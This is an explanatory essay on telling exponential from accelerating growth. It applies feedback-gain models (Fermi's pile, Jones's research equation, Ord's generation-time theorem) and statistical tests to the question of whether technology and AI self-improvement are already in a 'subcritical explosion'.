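# Is technology already in a subcritical explosion? Telling exponential from accelerating growth

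## Exponential growth and the ways of growing faster

Technology helps people make better technology. Engineers design new computer chips on computers that use older ones, and AI systems now write part of the code for their successors. How much this loop speeds up progress depends on the feedback gain, which is the further progress that one unit of progress brings about by helping research. At a gain of one or more, progress would run away without further outside effort. In a *subcritical explosion*, the gain is below one, so the loop still speeds up progress but people have to keep contributing effort from outside it. The term is an analogy to nuclear physics, where a subcritical lump of uranium multiplies the neutrons that reach it without sustaining a chain reaction. Whether technology is already in such a state depends first on whether progress has kept a constant growth rate or the growth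 rate itself has risen.

Forecasters need to know which kind of growth they are looking at because the two soon lead to very different forecasts. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (David Roodman, 2020) compares them for the world economy. Slowing population growth and the steady record of rich countries suggest growth of 2.5% a year or less in this century. Yet a model in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy fits estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE well, and the median year in which that model's output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman does not take the infinity literally, but the forecasts diverge long before then. A companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), extends a simple accelerating curve to 2037, which gives annual output of $500 trillion in 1990 dollars. Growth of 2.5% a year from the 2019 level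 of $74 trillion would give about $115 trillion by the same year.

### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The *growth rate* of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time, such as 30% a year. The *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double, is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years at a yearly growth rate g. That is 7.3 years at 10%, 2.6 years at 30% and 1.7 years at 50%. *Exponential growth* has a constant growth rate and therefore a constant doubling time. In *accelerating*, or super-exponential, growth, the growth rate rises, so the doubling time shrinks.

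The table shows two quantities that start at 100. One grows by 30% every year, and the other grows by 10% in the first year, 20% in the second, and so on.

| Year | Steady series (30% a year) | Its logarithm (base 10) | Rising series | Its growth rate in the year | Its logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.000 | 100 | – | 2.000 |
| 1 | 130 | 2.114 | 110 | 10% | 2.041 |
| 2 | 169 | 2.228 | 132 | 20% | 2.121 |
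| 3 | 220 | 2.342 | 172 | 30% | 2.235 |
| 4 | 286 | 2.456 | 240 | 40% | 2.381 |
| 5 | 371 | 2.570 | 360 | 50% | 2.557 |

Suppose two series start at 100. The steady series grows 30% every year, while the rising series grows 10% in the first year, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. After five years they are only about 3% apart, and both curve upward on a graph with a linear scale. After five more years, the steady series reaches 1,379 and the rising series reaches 6,704.

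The difference shows much sooner in the logarithms. A *logarithmic scale* gives every doubling the same height, so exponential growth becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher growth rate. The logarithm of the steady series increases by 0.114 each year. The logarithm of the rising series increases by 0.041 in the first year and 0.176 in the last, so its line bends upward. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, interpreted this kind of bend in two thousand years of population estimates as faster-than-exponential growth.

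### The power-law family

A growth rate can rise for outside reasons, for instance because governments spend more on research. It can also rise because the quantity feeds its own growth. The usual way to write the second case makes the speed of growth depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity being measured, such as the state of technology, and dA/dt is its speed, the amount it gains per unit of time. The constant k scales that speed, and r measures how strongly the speed depends on A. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1), which falls as A rises if r is below 1, stays at k if r equals 1, and rises with A if r is above 1.

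If A starts at A₀, the solution for r = 1 is the exponential A₀e^(kt), with a doubling time of ln 2 / k. For every other r it is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

When r is below 1, A grows as a power of time, linearly at r = 0 and quadratically at r = ½. When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero after a time 1/((r−1)g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate, and A becomes infinite. This growth is called *hyperbolic*, and the moment when A becomes infinite is a *finite-time singularity*.

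This is because each doubling in this family takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The next table gives the first three doubling times, in years, for quantities that all initially grow at 5% a year, compounded continuously.

| r | Kind of growth | First doubling | Second | Third | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 20.0 | 40.0 | 80.0 | none |
| ½ | quadratic | 16.6 | 23.4 | 33.1 | none |
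| 1 | exponential | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 | none |
| 1½ | hyperbolic | 11.7 | 8.3 | 5.9 | after 40 years |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | after 20 years |

In the last row, the doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These times add up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) wrote that he was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. His own solution shows that any exponent above 1 is enough, though the singularity is very far off when the exponent is near 1. At r = 1.01 and a starting growth rate of 5%, it comes after 2,000 years. Over the first two centuries, this hyperbolic curve grows about 38,000-fold and the matching exponential about 22,000-fold, a small difference given how rough historical data are over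 such a period.

Exponential growth (r = 1) requires no interaction among the growing parts, since two populations that each grow at 3% a year still grow at 3% when counted together. Roodman takes this point from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, writing in 1960. A growth rate that rises with size requires either some interaction, such as people copying one another's inventions, or a push from outside.

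### Acceleration without a singularity

Every accelerating curve in the power-law family reaches a singularity, but this follows from the choice of formula and isn't true of all accelerating growth. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A) and finds curves that accelerate without reaching a singularity.

His main example is dA/dt = A log A, with the natural logarithm. The growth rate is log A, which rises by 0.69 with every doubling. Successive doublings get shorter roughly in the pattern 1, ½, ⅓, ¼. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, unlike the sum of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, so A stays finite at every date. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. This is *double exponential growth*, meaning that the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit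 of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three.

Such an equation is less contrived than it looks. Ord imagines A as a number of AI researchers, each of whom contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, had reached the same form much earlier. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), justifies it by the value of a network to each of its users. The appendix also derives double exponential growth in a second way, which matters for any argument about causes. In that model, knowledge would grow only exponentially from its own feedback, and the acceleration comes from exponential growth in spending on computation.

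Growth can also accelerate more mildly. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI ability, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, it equals 0.1t at month t. Integrating this rate gives log A = 0.05t², so A grows as exp(0.05t²). Written in terms of A, the equation is dA/dt = A√(0.2 log A), which rises more slowly with A than A log A does. The growth rate increases without bound, but A remains finite in every month.

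Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, follow earlier work in calling a growth rate that rises without bound a "Type I growth explosion" and infinite output in finite time a "Type II growth explosion."

What separates them is a single integral. Provided that f(A) stays positive, so that growth never stalls, a singularity occurs exactly when

∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity,

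has a finite value, and that value is the time until the singularity. The reasoning is short. If A gains f(A) units a year at level A, then gaining one more unit takes about 1/f(A) years. The integral adds up these waiting times over the whole climb. When they shrink fast enough for the total to be finite, the climb to infinity ends on a date; when the total has no limit, the climb goes on for ever. The integral is finite for A^1.01 and for A(log A)², and infinite for A and for A log A. Mathematicians knew the test before Ord applied it to AI: it appears as the Osgood condition in *The Osgood condition for stochastic partial differential equations* (2019).

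Ord concludes that measurements can show that a growth rate has risen, but not that a singularity lies ahead, without strong assumptions about the shape of f. The integral runs over all levels up to infinity, while data cover only the levels reached so far, and slow growth in one stretch can offset fast growth in another, or the reverse. Ord adds that real feedback works in steps, and that a singularity would need the generation time, the time one turn of the loop takes, to shrink to zero fast enough. This seems a good reason to expect accelerating growth without a singularity more often than the power-law formula suggests.

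### How such curves end

No physical quantity can follow an exponential curve, or any of these accelerating ones, forever. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asked for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square as on the one before. By the last square the total is 18 million trillion grains, and growing them would require fields covering twice the Earth's surface, oceans included.

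The simplest equation for growth that levels off is the logistic one, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling. Its graph is an *S-curve*, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out below K. The growth rate is k(1 − A/K), which stays close to k while A is small, so the start looks exponential. A quantity that begins at a millionth of its ceiling can double thirteen times before it reaches 1% of it, and its growth rate drops by less than 1% along the way. Ordinary measurement error would hide a drop of that size. The growth rate has fallen by half when the quantity reaches half its ceiling, which is also where the curve stops bending upward. A long straight line on a logarithmic scale is therefore weak evidence about how far away the ceiling is.

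Hyperbolic growth can run into a ceiling in the same way, and for most of its course the ceiling makes little difference. Suppose r = 2 and the ceiling is one thousand times the starting level. The pure hyperbola only doubles in the first half of the time to the singularity. After 99% of that time, it reaches a hundred times the starting level, which is still just a tenth of the ceiling. The equation can therefore describe growth for nearly all of the time before the singularity, even though its prediction at the end is absurd. Ord makes the general point that a model may work only within a limited range and still outperform equally simple rivals there.

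A hyperbolic curve can stop fitting real data well before its singularity. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population data, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, so the curve failed almost six decades before its singularity. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime. Something the equation leaves out has to take over before the predicted date, perhaps long before.

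A limit can also apply to the growth rate rather than the level, in which case accelerating growth settles into a fast exponential. Ord finds this plausible for AI that improves AI, because some steps will always take a minimum amount of time.

### What "accelerating" means

Popular writing often uses "accelerating" without distinguishing between these kinds of growth. A car accelerates when its speed rises, and in that sense all exponential growth accelerates, because it adds more each year than the year before. Quadratic growth does too, even though its percentage growth rate falls. The Long Now Foundation's (2005) summary of a talk by Kurzweil equates history that "self-accelerates" with progress "in an exponential fashion".

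Kurzweil's best-known figure, from a 2001 essay, is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In his calculation, the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten years at twice the 2001 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, do add up to 20,460 years. But yearly progress that doubles every decade is ordinary exponential growth, at a constant rate of about 7% a year.

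Kurzweil makes a stronger claim in the same essay, that the speed of computers per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time of writing. If the data are right, this shrinking doubling time is acceleration in the strict sense, and he calls it "double" exponential growth. Even so, his "Singularity" involves no infinite value. He writes that growth rates stay finite, and *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) compares the term to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer finds it difficult to see beyond.

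Here, *accelerating* growth means a rising growth rate, so exponential growth does not count, however steep it looks. *Finite-time singularity* has its mathematical meaning, the date at which an equation gives an infinite value.

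## What a subcritical explosion would be

Alan Turing compared minds with nuclear chain reactions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On this view, a machine responds to an idea someone gives it and then stops. Turing likened such a machine to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, below its critical size. A neutron that enters the pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance can keep growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, because an idea presented to one of them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and turned one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but did not claim that the comparison proved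 anything.

Turing's chain reaction takes place inside a single mind. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, applied the idea to machines that design machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's first description of this process to 1959. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He named the process an "intelligence explosion" in his 1965 paper. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

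Good considered this outcome unquestionable, but he didn't specify how much each machine would improve on the last. The improvements may shrink with each generation, in which case the process peters out. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the assumption Good needed, which is that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

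### The pile at Chicago

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explained the missing quantity with the first human-made critical reaction. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team ran a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of neutrons produced by the fissions that one neutron causes. Cadmium-covered rods kept k down by absorbing neutrons. The team pulled one rod out six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After a final twelve-inch pull, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

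The earlier steps show what a subcritical pile does. Uranium releases a few neutrons spontaneously, and these act as an outside source. Each source neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. Counting the original neutron, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1−k)

This comes to 2 neutrons at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. Without a source, the neutrons already in the pile die out if k is below 1, however close. At k = 1 or above, the sum grows without limit.

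Yudkowsky used k to sort opinions about AI that improves AI, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. An AI might push a control rod back out, which uranium bricks do not do. He called the case where k is far below one an "intelligence fizzle". For example, suppose that an amount of work w produces an improvement of log(w), which is then added to the work. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first improvement is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the total improvement to 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy in an "intelligence combustion". An "intelligence explosion" requires k well above one and a fast feedback loop.

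None of these labels fits a gain of 0.5 or 0.8, where feedback supplies much of the progress but cannot keep it going alone. The term "subcritical explosion" would best describe growth in this range.

### The feedback gain in research

To carry the pile over to research, one needs an equation for how research produces technology. The economist Charles Jones proposed a widely used one in 1995, which Ord writes as

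dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time.
- L is research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work and poor coordination. At λ = ½, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their yearly output by only 1.41.
- β, which is above 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. At β = 1, a fixed research staff adds the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage contribution halves each time technology doubles.

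If technology helps the researchers, then L = H·A^s, where H is human labour, which grows at a rate n. The exponent s measures how much technology multiplies that labour. At s = 1, doubling technology lets each person do the work of two, and at s = 0 technology does not help.

The steady growth rate follows in a few steps. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, g = δL^λ A^(−β). For g to stay constant, L^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. L grows at the rate n + sg, because human labour contributes n and better technology contributes sg. The condition is therefore λ(n + sg) = βg, and solving it for g gives

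g = (λn/β) / (1−k), with k = λs/β

The first factor, λn/β, is the growth rate that human labour would sustain without any feedback. The second is the multiplier from the pile. To see why k is the feedback gain, suppose that technology improves by 1%. This adds s% to research labour. A sustained 1% increase in labour eventually makes technology λ/β% better than it would have been. The original improvement therefore leads to a further λs/β%, which leads to more in turn. The scale used to measure technology doesn't affect k. For example, replacing A with its square halves both s and β.

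The next table is an illustration, not an estimate for any real field. It assumes λ = ½, β = 1, human research labour growing at 4% a year, and continuous compounding.

| Feedback gain k | Exponent s | Multiplier 1/(1−k) | Steady growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2% a year | 35 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 4% | 17 years |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 5 | 10% | 7 years |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 10 | 20% | 3.5 years |
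| above 1 | above 2 | no limit | none | keeps shrinking |

A gain of 0.5 doubles the steady growth rate, and a gain of 0.8 multiplies it by five. Small changes in the gain matter much more near the threshold. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increases the growth rate by about a ninth, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the rate. An estimate of the gain near 0.9 therefore has to be very precise to support conclusions about the growth rate.

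The comparison with the pile is inexact because technology accumulates, whereas neutrons disappear. The neutron source therefore corresponds to the growth of human labour, not the amount of it. If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but at a falling growth rate. For a gain below one, that rate halves after 1/(λn) years, where n is the earlier growth rate of labour. In the table's example, this is 50 years for every gain shown below one.

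The gain also depends on which inputs count as outside the loop. Ord recounts Jones's suggestion that technology allowed the population to grow exponentially. If better technology feeds more people and some of them become researchers, population growth can count as part of the loop, and the same history has a higher gain. Yudkowsky describes a view, tentatively attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, that puts the whole world economy in the loop and takes its roughly exponential growth as a sign that k is slightly above one. If human labour is the outside input instead, as in the derivation above, the same steady growth fits any gain below one.

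### When the gain rises

A constant gain below one produces exponential growth in the long run, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Feedback could have produced half of the growth for a century and the line would still be straight, so a straight line doesn't show that feedback is absent.

Growth accelerates when the gain rises, and partial automation can raise it. Suppose people and machines do interchangeable research work, and the machines' output is proportional to A. The exponent s then equals the machines' share of the work. If λ/β is 1, the gain rises from 0 towards 1 as that share rises from zero to 100%. If λ/β is 1.5, the gain passes 1 when machines do two-thirds of the work. Growth before that point is subcritical, even though the growth rate is rising.

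When the gain rises, growth takes time to reach its new steady rate. If the gain in the table's example jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, the steady rate doubles from 2% to 4%, but growth reaches only about 2.7% after 35 years and 3.5% after a century. The delay depends on λn, the growth rate of human labour scaled by λ. The gap between 1/g and its steady value halves every 35 years when λn is 2% a year, and would halve about every 17 months if λn were 50% a year. A change in the gain would therefore show up much sooner in a field with fast-growing research inputs.

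The same equations limit how fast subcritical growth can accelerate. When k is allowed to change over time, the growth rate obeys

dg/dt = g[λn − β(1−k)g]

As long as k is below one, the second term in the bracket slows the rise, so the growth rate can never itself grow faster than λn. At a gain of exactly one, it grows at λn, which gives double exponential growth if labour keeps growing at a steady rate. Above one, the second term adds to the rise and the equation has a finite-time singularity. In the table's example, a growth rate that doubled within ten years would mean either that research inputs had sped up or that the gain had passed one. The λn bound holds only within the model, and it fails if researchers suddenly put a stock of existing technology to new use.

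### Generation time

The gain determines whether a reaction can sustain itself, but not how fast it runs. In Fermi's pile at Chicago, k was 1.0006. About 0.6% of the neutrons from fission come out late, when short-lived fission products break down. According to Yudkowsky, if k had been 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Doubling takes about 1,150 generations either way, but the delay stretched the average generation from less than a ten-thousandth of a second to about a tenth of a second. This gave Fermi time to shut the pile down.

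Ord's generation time, the length of one turn of a feedback loop, is the counterpart of this average. Differential equations leave out this time because they let every improvement feed back at once. For example, if dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each turn of the loop instead takes one unit and adds A² at the end, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Growth still accelerates, roughly double exponentially, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many turns have happened by then and each adds a finite amount.

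A singularity therefore requires the turns to get shorter. Ord's theorem concerns a loop whose nth turn takes a time Tₙ and leaves ability at a level Aₙ. The loop has a singularity exactly when

- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit before some date, and
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

A singularity requires both conditions. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and adding just 1/n to A each turn is enough for a singularity. Ord concludes that shortening the generation time matters more for a singularity than making each improvement larger.

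The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had described such a loop in 1985. Ord gives a simplified version in which AI does all the work of making computers faster, so that each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the loop reaches infinite speed after four. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the fuller equations:

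dC/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = aC

C is the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is computing power per dollar. R is yearly spending on AI, and a is a constant. Spending on AI adds machine researchers, and more researchers make computers cheaper sooner. C and x both start at 1, and x initially doubles every four years. The singularity then comes after about four and a half years at R = 1, 11 years at R = 0.1 and 21 years at R = 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

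This result depends on a strong assumption in Solomonoff's equations, that a community of fixed size can double computing power at the same pace forever (β = 0 in Jones's notation). Without any fishing-out effect, even slight feedback leads to runaway growth. Ord objects that chipmakers have needed more and more labour and capital to maintain their pace, and that there are limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

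In one of Moravec's related models, knowledge grows through human work plus computer work, and computer speed V grows exponentially with knowledge. In suitable units, the growth rate of V is 1 + V, where the 1 is the human contribution. If human work alone would double computer speed every 18 months, the growth rate is only 1% above its human-only level ten years before the singularity, 11% above it five years before, and twice that level 18 months before. Ordinary measurement error would hide the feedback for most of the period the series covers.

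*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models an even sharper switch. Progress is exactly exponential while humans do the engineering, then becomes hyperbolic when AI matches them and takes over. If performance doubles every 18 months until then, the singularity follows 2.2 years after the switch. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the real change would probably be gradual, in which case an upward bend on a logarithmic scale could give early warning.

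Ord doubts that any real loop can shrink its generation time towards zero. Inventing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main training run of an AI model takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds, but Ord expects such changes to eventually stop yielding improvements if the model stays the same. A minimum generation time would rule out a singularity but allow very fast growth.

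Growth can therefore avoid a singularity without being subcritical. "Subcritical" describes the strength of the feedback, whereas Ord's distinction concerns the shape of the curve. A loop with a gain above one and a minimum generation time would run away without outside effort but never reach a singularity. A loop with a gain below one also never reaches a singularity, but it slows down when outside effort stops growing. Both loops could produce the same rising growth rates, so the curve alone may not show which one produced it.

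Authors are harder to compare because they use the letter r for different things. Ord uses it for the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r, where k is only a constant that scales the speed. When AI does all the research, so that labour is computing power multiplied by the efficiency A, this exponent is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds one exactly when λ/β, the feedback gain for s = 1, exceeds one. In Sandberg's equation for an S-curve, r is a growth rate, and in Kendiukhov's model it is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

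### The three premises and their rivals

The argument that technology is already in a subcritical explosion has three premises:

1. Growth rates have risen.
2. Feedback from technology to research caused the rise.
3. The feedback gain is still below one.

The three premises need different kinds of evidence. A good enough time series can settle the first. The second requires a comparison with research inputs, because the steady rate (λn/β)/(1−k) also rises if governments and companies simply expand research faster. The third is that if that expansion stopped, growth would slow at a gain below one and speed up at a gain above one. No one is likely to run this experiment on a whole economy, so most of the evidence for the third premise has to come from estimates of λ, β and s.

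Some writers reject the first premise because they see steady exponential growth. Kendiukhov describes both economic growth and AI progress as exponential so far. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the help that AI gives to AI researchers a "larval" form of self-improvement, yet described technological progress as one smooth exponential curve. The two claims are compatible, since feedback with a constant gain below one produces such a curve.

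Hanson accepts that growth has sped up over the long run but describes the change as a few separate jumps. As Sandberg summarises it, the world economy passed through hunting, farming and industrial eras, each with a roughly constant growth rate. In this account, new technologies that changed the structure of the economy caused the shifts between eras. If so, a rising average growth rate is not evidence of a feedback loop that gradually strengthens. Feedback could still have contributed to the jumps, so Hanson's account challenges the second premise without refuting it.

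Others think the fast part is half over or already past. Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to a list of evolutionary turning points and put the present about halfway along it. D. J. LePoire did the same for discoveries in physics and put the midpoint in 1925. Sandberg warns that such lists are easy to cherry-pick and that recent events look more dramatic because more records of them survive. These problems weaken any conclusion drawn from the lists, including the conclusion that the fast part is still ahead.

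The third premise is also disputed. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, more people produce more technology and more technology feeds more people, with no fishing-out effect. Growth is therefore hyperbolic, and the gain of the whole loop is above one. The gain is also above one in Roodman's model of world output, in which growth rises with the size of the economy. Both models count people as part of the loop, so their gain can be above one even if the gain is below one for technology that helps a separately growing human workforce.

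### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) criticises the growth assumptions behind all such arguments. He challenges the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

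One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers, so replacing people with AI would not remove it. Jones's equation already includes this effect as β, so feedback can exist and still be too weak to cause a runaway.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster. If technology makes nine-tenths of research A times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, a further 1% improvement in A raises research output by 0.9% at A = 1, 0.47% at A = 10, and only 0.08% at A = 100. The exponent s falls as A grows, and the gain falls with it. Partial automation can thus raise the gain at first and lower it later. The net effect depends on whether automation keeps reaching new tasks before the remaining ones limit overall speed. Physical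 limits also lower the gain. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

These reasons count against a gain that stays above one. They weaken the claim of a subcritical explosion much less, and they partly support its third premise. They would refute the claim only if they showed that the gain is close to zero, which Thorstad does not try to show.

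His last reason is that AI ability may not have grown fast at all. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If ability grows that slowly, its contribution to research might be small too. Part of this finding depends on the scale used to measure ability, though. Ord points out that the Elo rating used for chess is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength. Thorstad also wrote that no one had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. A year later, the research organisation METR published its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI model completes successfully half the time. Ord describes its growth as exponential or perhaps faster,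 but he does not think it measures intelligence in general.

Thorstad and Ord agree that evidence from one period cannot establish how growth will continue. Chalmers defended his assumption by arguing that Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad doubts that the difference was modest. He also replies that the example comes from a single moment, at the very start of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. This second objection is strong against forecasts of a sustained explosion, but judging whether feedback is speeding up progress now requires evidence only from the present and recent past.

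## How to test whether a growth rate is constant

To test the first premise, that growth rates have risen, an analyst checks whether the logarithm of a series, plotted over time, bends upward by more than chance would explain. This is hard because random shocks also bend the line, and over a decade or so they often bend it more than a real change in the growth rate would.

### The procedure

1. Choose the measure and the first and last dates before looking at the results. Anyone who tries many start dates and reports the most striking one can find acceleration in a series that has none.
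2. Take the natural logarithm of each value and plot it against time.
3. Fit a straight line. Its slope is the log growth rate. A slope of 0.30 means growth of 35% a year.
4. Plot the residuals, which are the gaps between the data and the line. Accelerating growth tends to leave positive residuals at both ends and negative ones in the middle.
5. Check whether neighbouring residuals resemble each other. If they do, fit the line again with a method that allows for correlated errors.
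6. Fit a more flexible curve that contains the exponential as a special case, and check whether it fits better by more than chance would explain.

The fifth step matters because an ordinary straight-line fit assumes that errors are independent, and an analyst who ignores correlation between them will find acceleration far too often. Errors in technology data are rarely independent, since a computer design that beats the trend one year usually still beats it the next. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) checked straight-line fits to six measures of information technology and found both a bend and correlated errors in the residuals. It then used a model in which the correlation between two errors fades exponentially with the time between them. If the characteristic time is five years, errors one year apart have a correlation of 0.82,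 and forty yearly observations carry about as much information about an average level as four or five independent ones.

### Three curves that contain the exponential

The simplest extension adds a squared term to the line:

log y = a + bt + ct²

One test fits the curve a + bt + ct² to the logarithm of the quantity, where t is time. The growth rate is then b + 2ct, which is constant if c is zero and rises steadily if c is positive. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) applies this method to warming since 1970. It uses temperature itself instead of its logarithm, because a constant rate of warming means the same number of degrees every decade.

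A breakpoint model uses two straight lines that meet at a date τ. The slope is b before τ and b + d afterwards, so growth is exponential throughout if d is zero. This model suits a sudden change, such as the arrival of a new kind of machine.

The Box-Cox family, which the statisticians George Box and David Cox proposed in 1964, straightens the data instead of bending the line. It replaces y with

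(y^λ − 1)/λ, or log y if λ = 0

and the analyst looks for the λ that brings the transformed data closest to a straight line. (This λ is unrelated to the exponent for duplicated research in Jones's equation.) If the best λ is 1, growth is linear, and if it is ½, growth is quadratic. Zero means exponential growth, and a negative value means accelerating growth. *Sub-exponential Growth Dynamics in Complex Systems* (2025) uses the transformation to compare how new words and names spread in Japanese. Their growth ranges from nearly linear to nearly exponential, yet the transformed series all follow one straight line.

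This family of transformations is another form of the power-law equation dA/dt = kA^r. If the transformed series rises by a constant amount b each year, then dy/dt = b·y^(1−λ), so r equals 1 − λ. The doubling time changes by λ ln 2 years each year. At λ = −0.1, for example, a doubling time of two years shrinks by about 25 days a year and reaches zero after 29 years.

A negative λ is evidence of acceleration, but the singularity it implies follows from the power-law formula. Nagy and colleagues rejected λ = 0 for all six series but still found the singularity dates too uncertain to be meaningful.

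### Comparing the fits

An extra parameter almost always improves a fit a little, even when growth is exactly exponential. A likelihood-ratio test accounts for this by comparing the *likelihood* of the best exponential with that of the best curve from the larger family. A curve's likelihood is how probable the observed data would be if the curve were correct. If growth is truly exponential and the larger family has one extra parameter, twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples, so analysts usually reject the exponential when it exceeds that value.

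The standard significance cutoffs are too lenient for a breakpoint whose date is chosen from the same data. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell any story they like by selecting segments, and they estimate the breakpoint by computer to avoid this. That removes human bias, but searching many dates can still turn up a breakpoint by chance. A safer method is to simulate many exponential series with realistic noise, search each for its best breakpoint, and see how often the improvement in fit is as large as in the real data.

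*Information criteria* can also compare curves when neither is a special case of the other, such as a hyperbola and a broken line. Each criterion adds a penalty for every parameter to minus twice the log-likelihood, and a lower score is better. The penalty per parameter is 2 for the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the logarithm of the number of data points for the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is 3.4 for thirty points. A broken line has two more parameters than an exponential, so it must make the data at least 7 times as probable as the exponential does to score better on AIC, and 30 times as probable to score better on BIC with thirty points.

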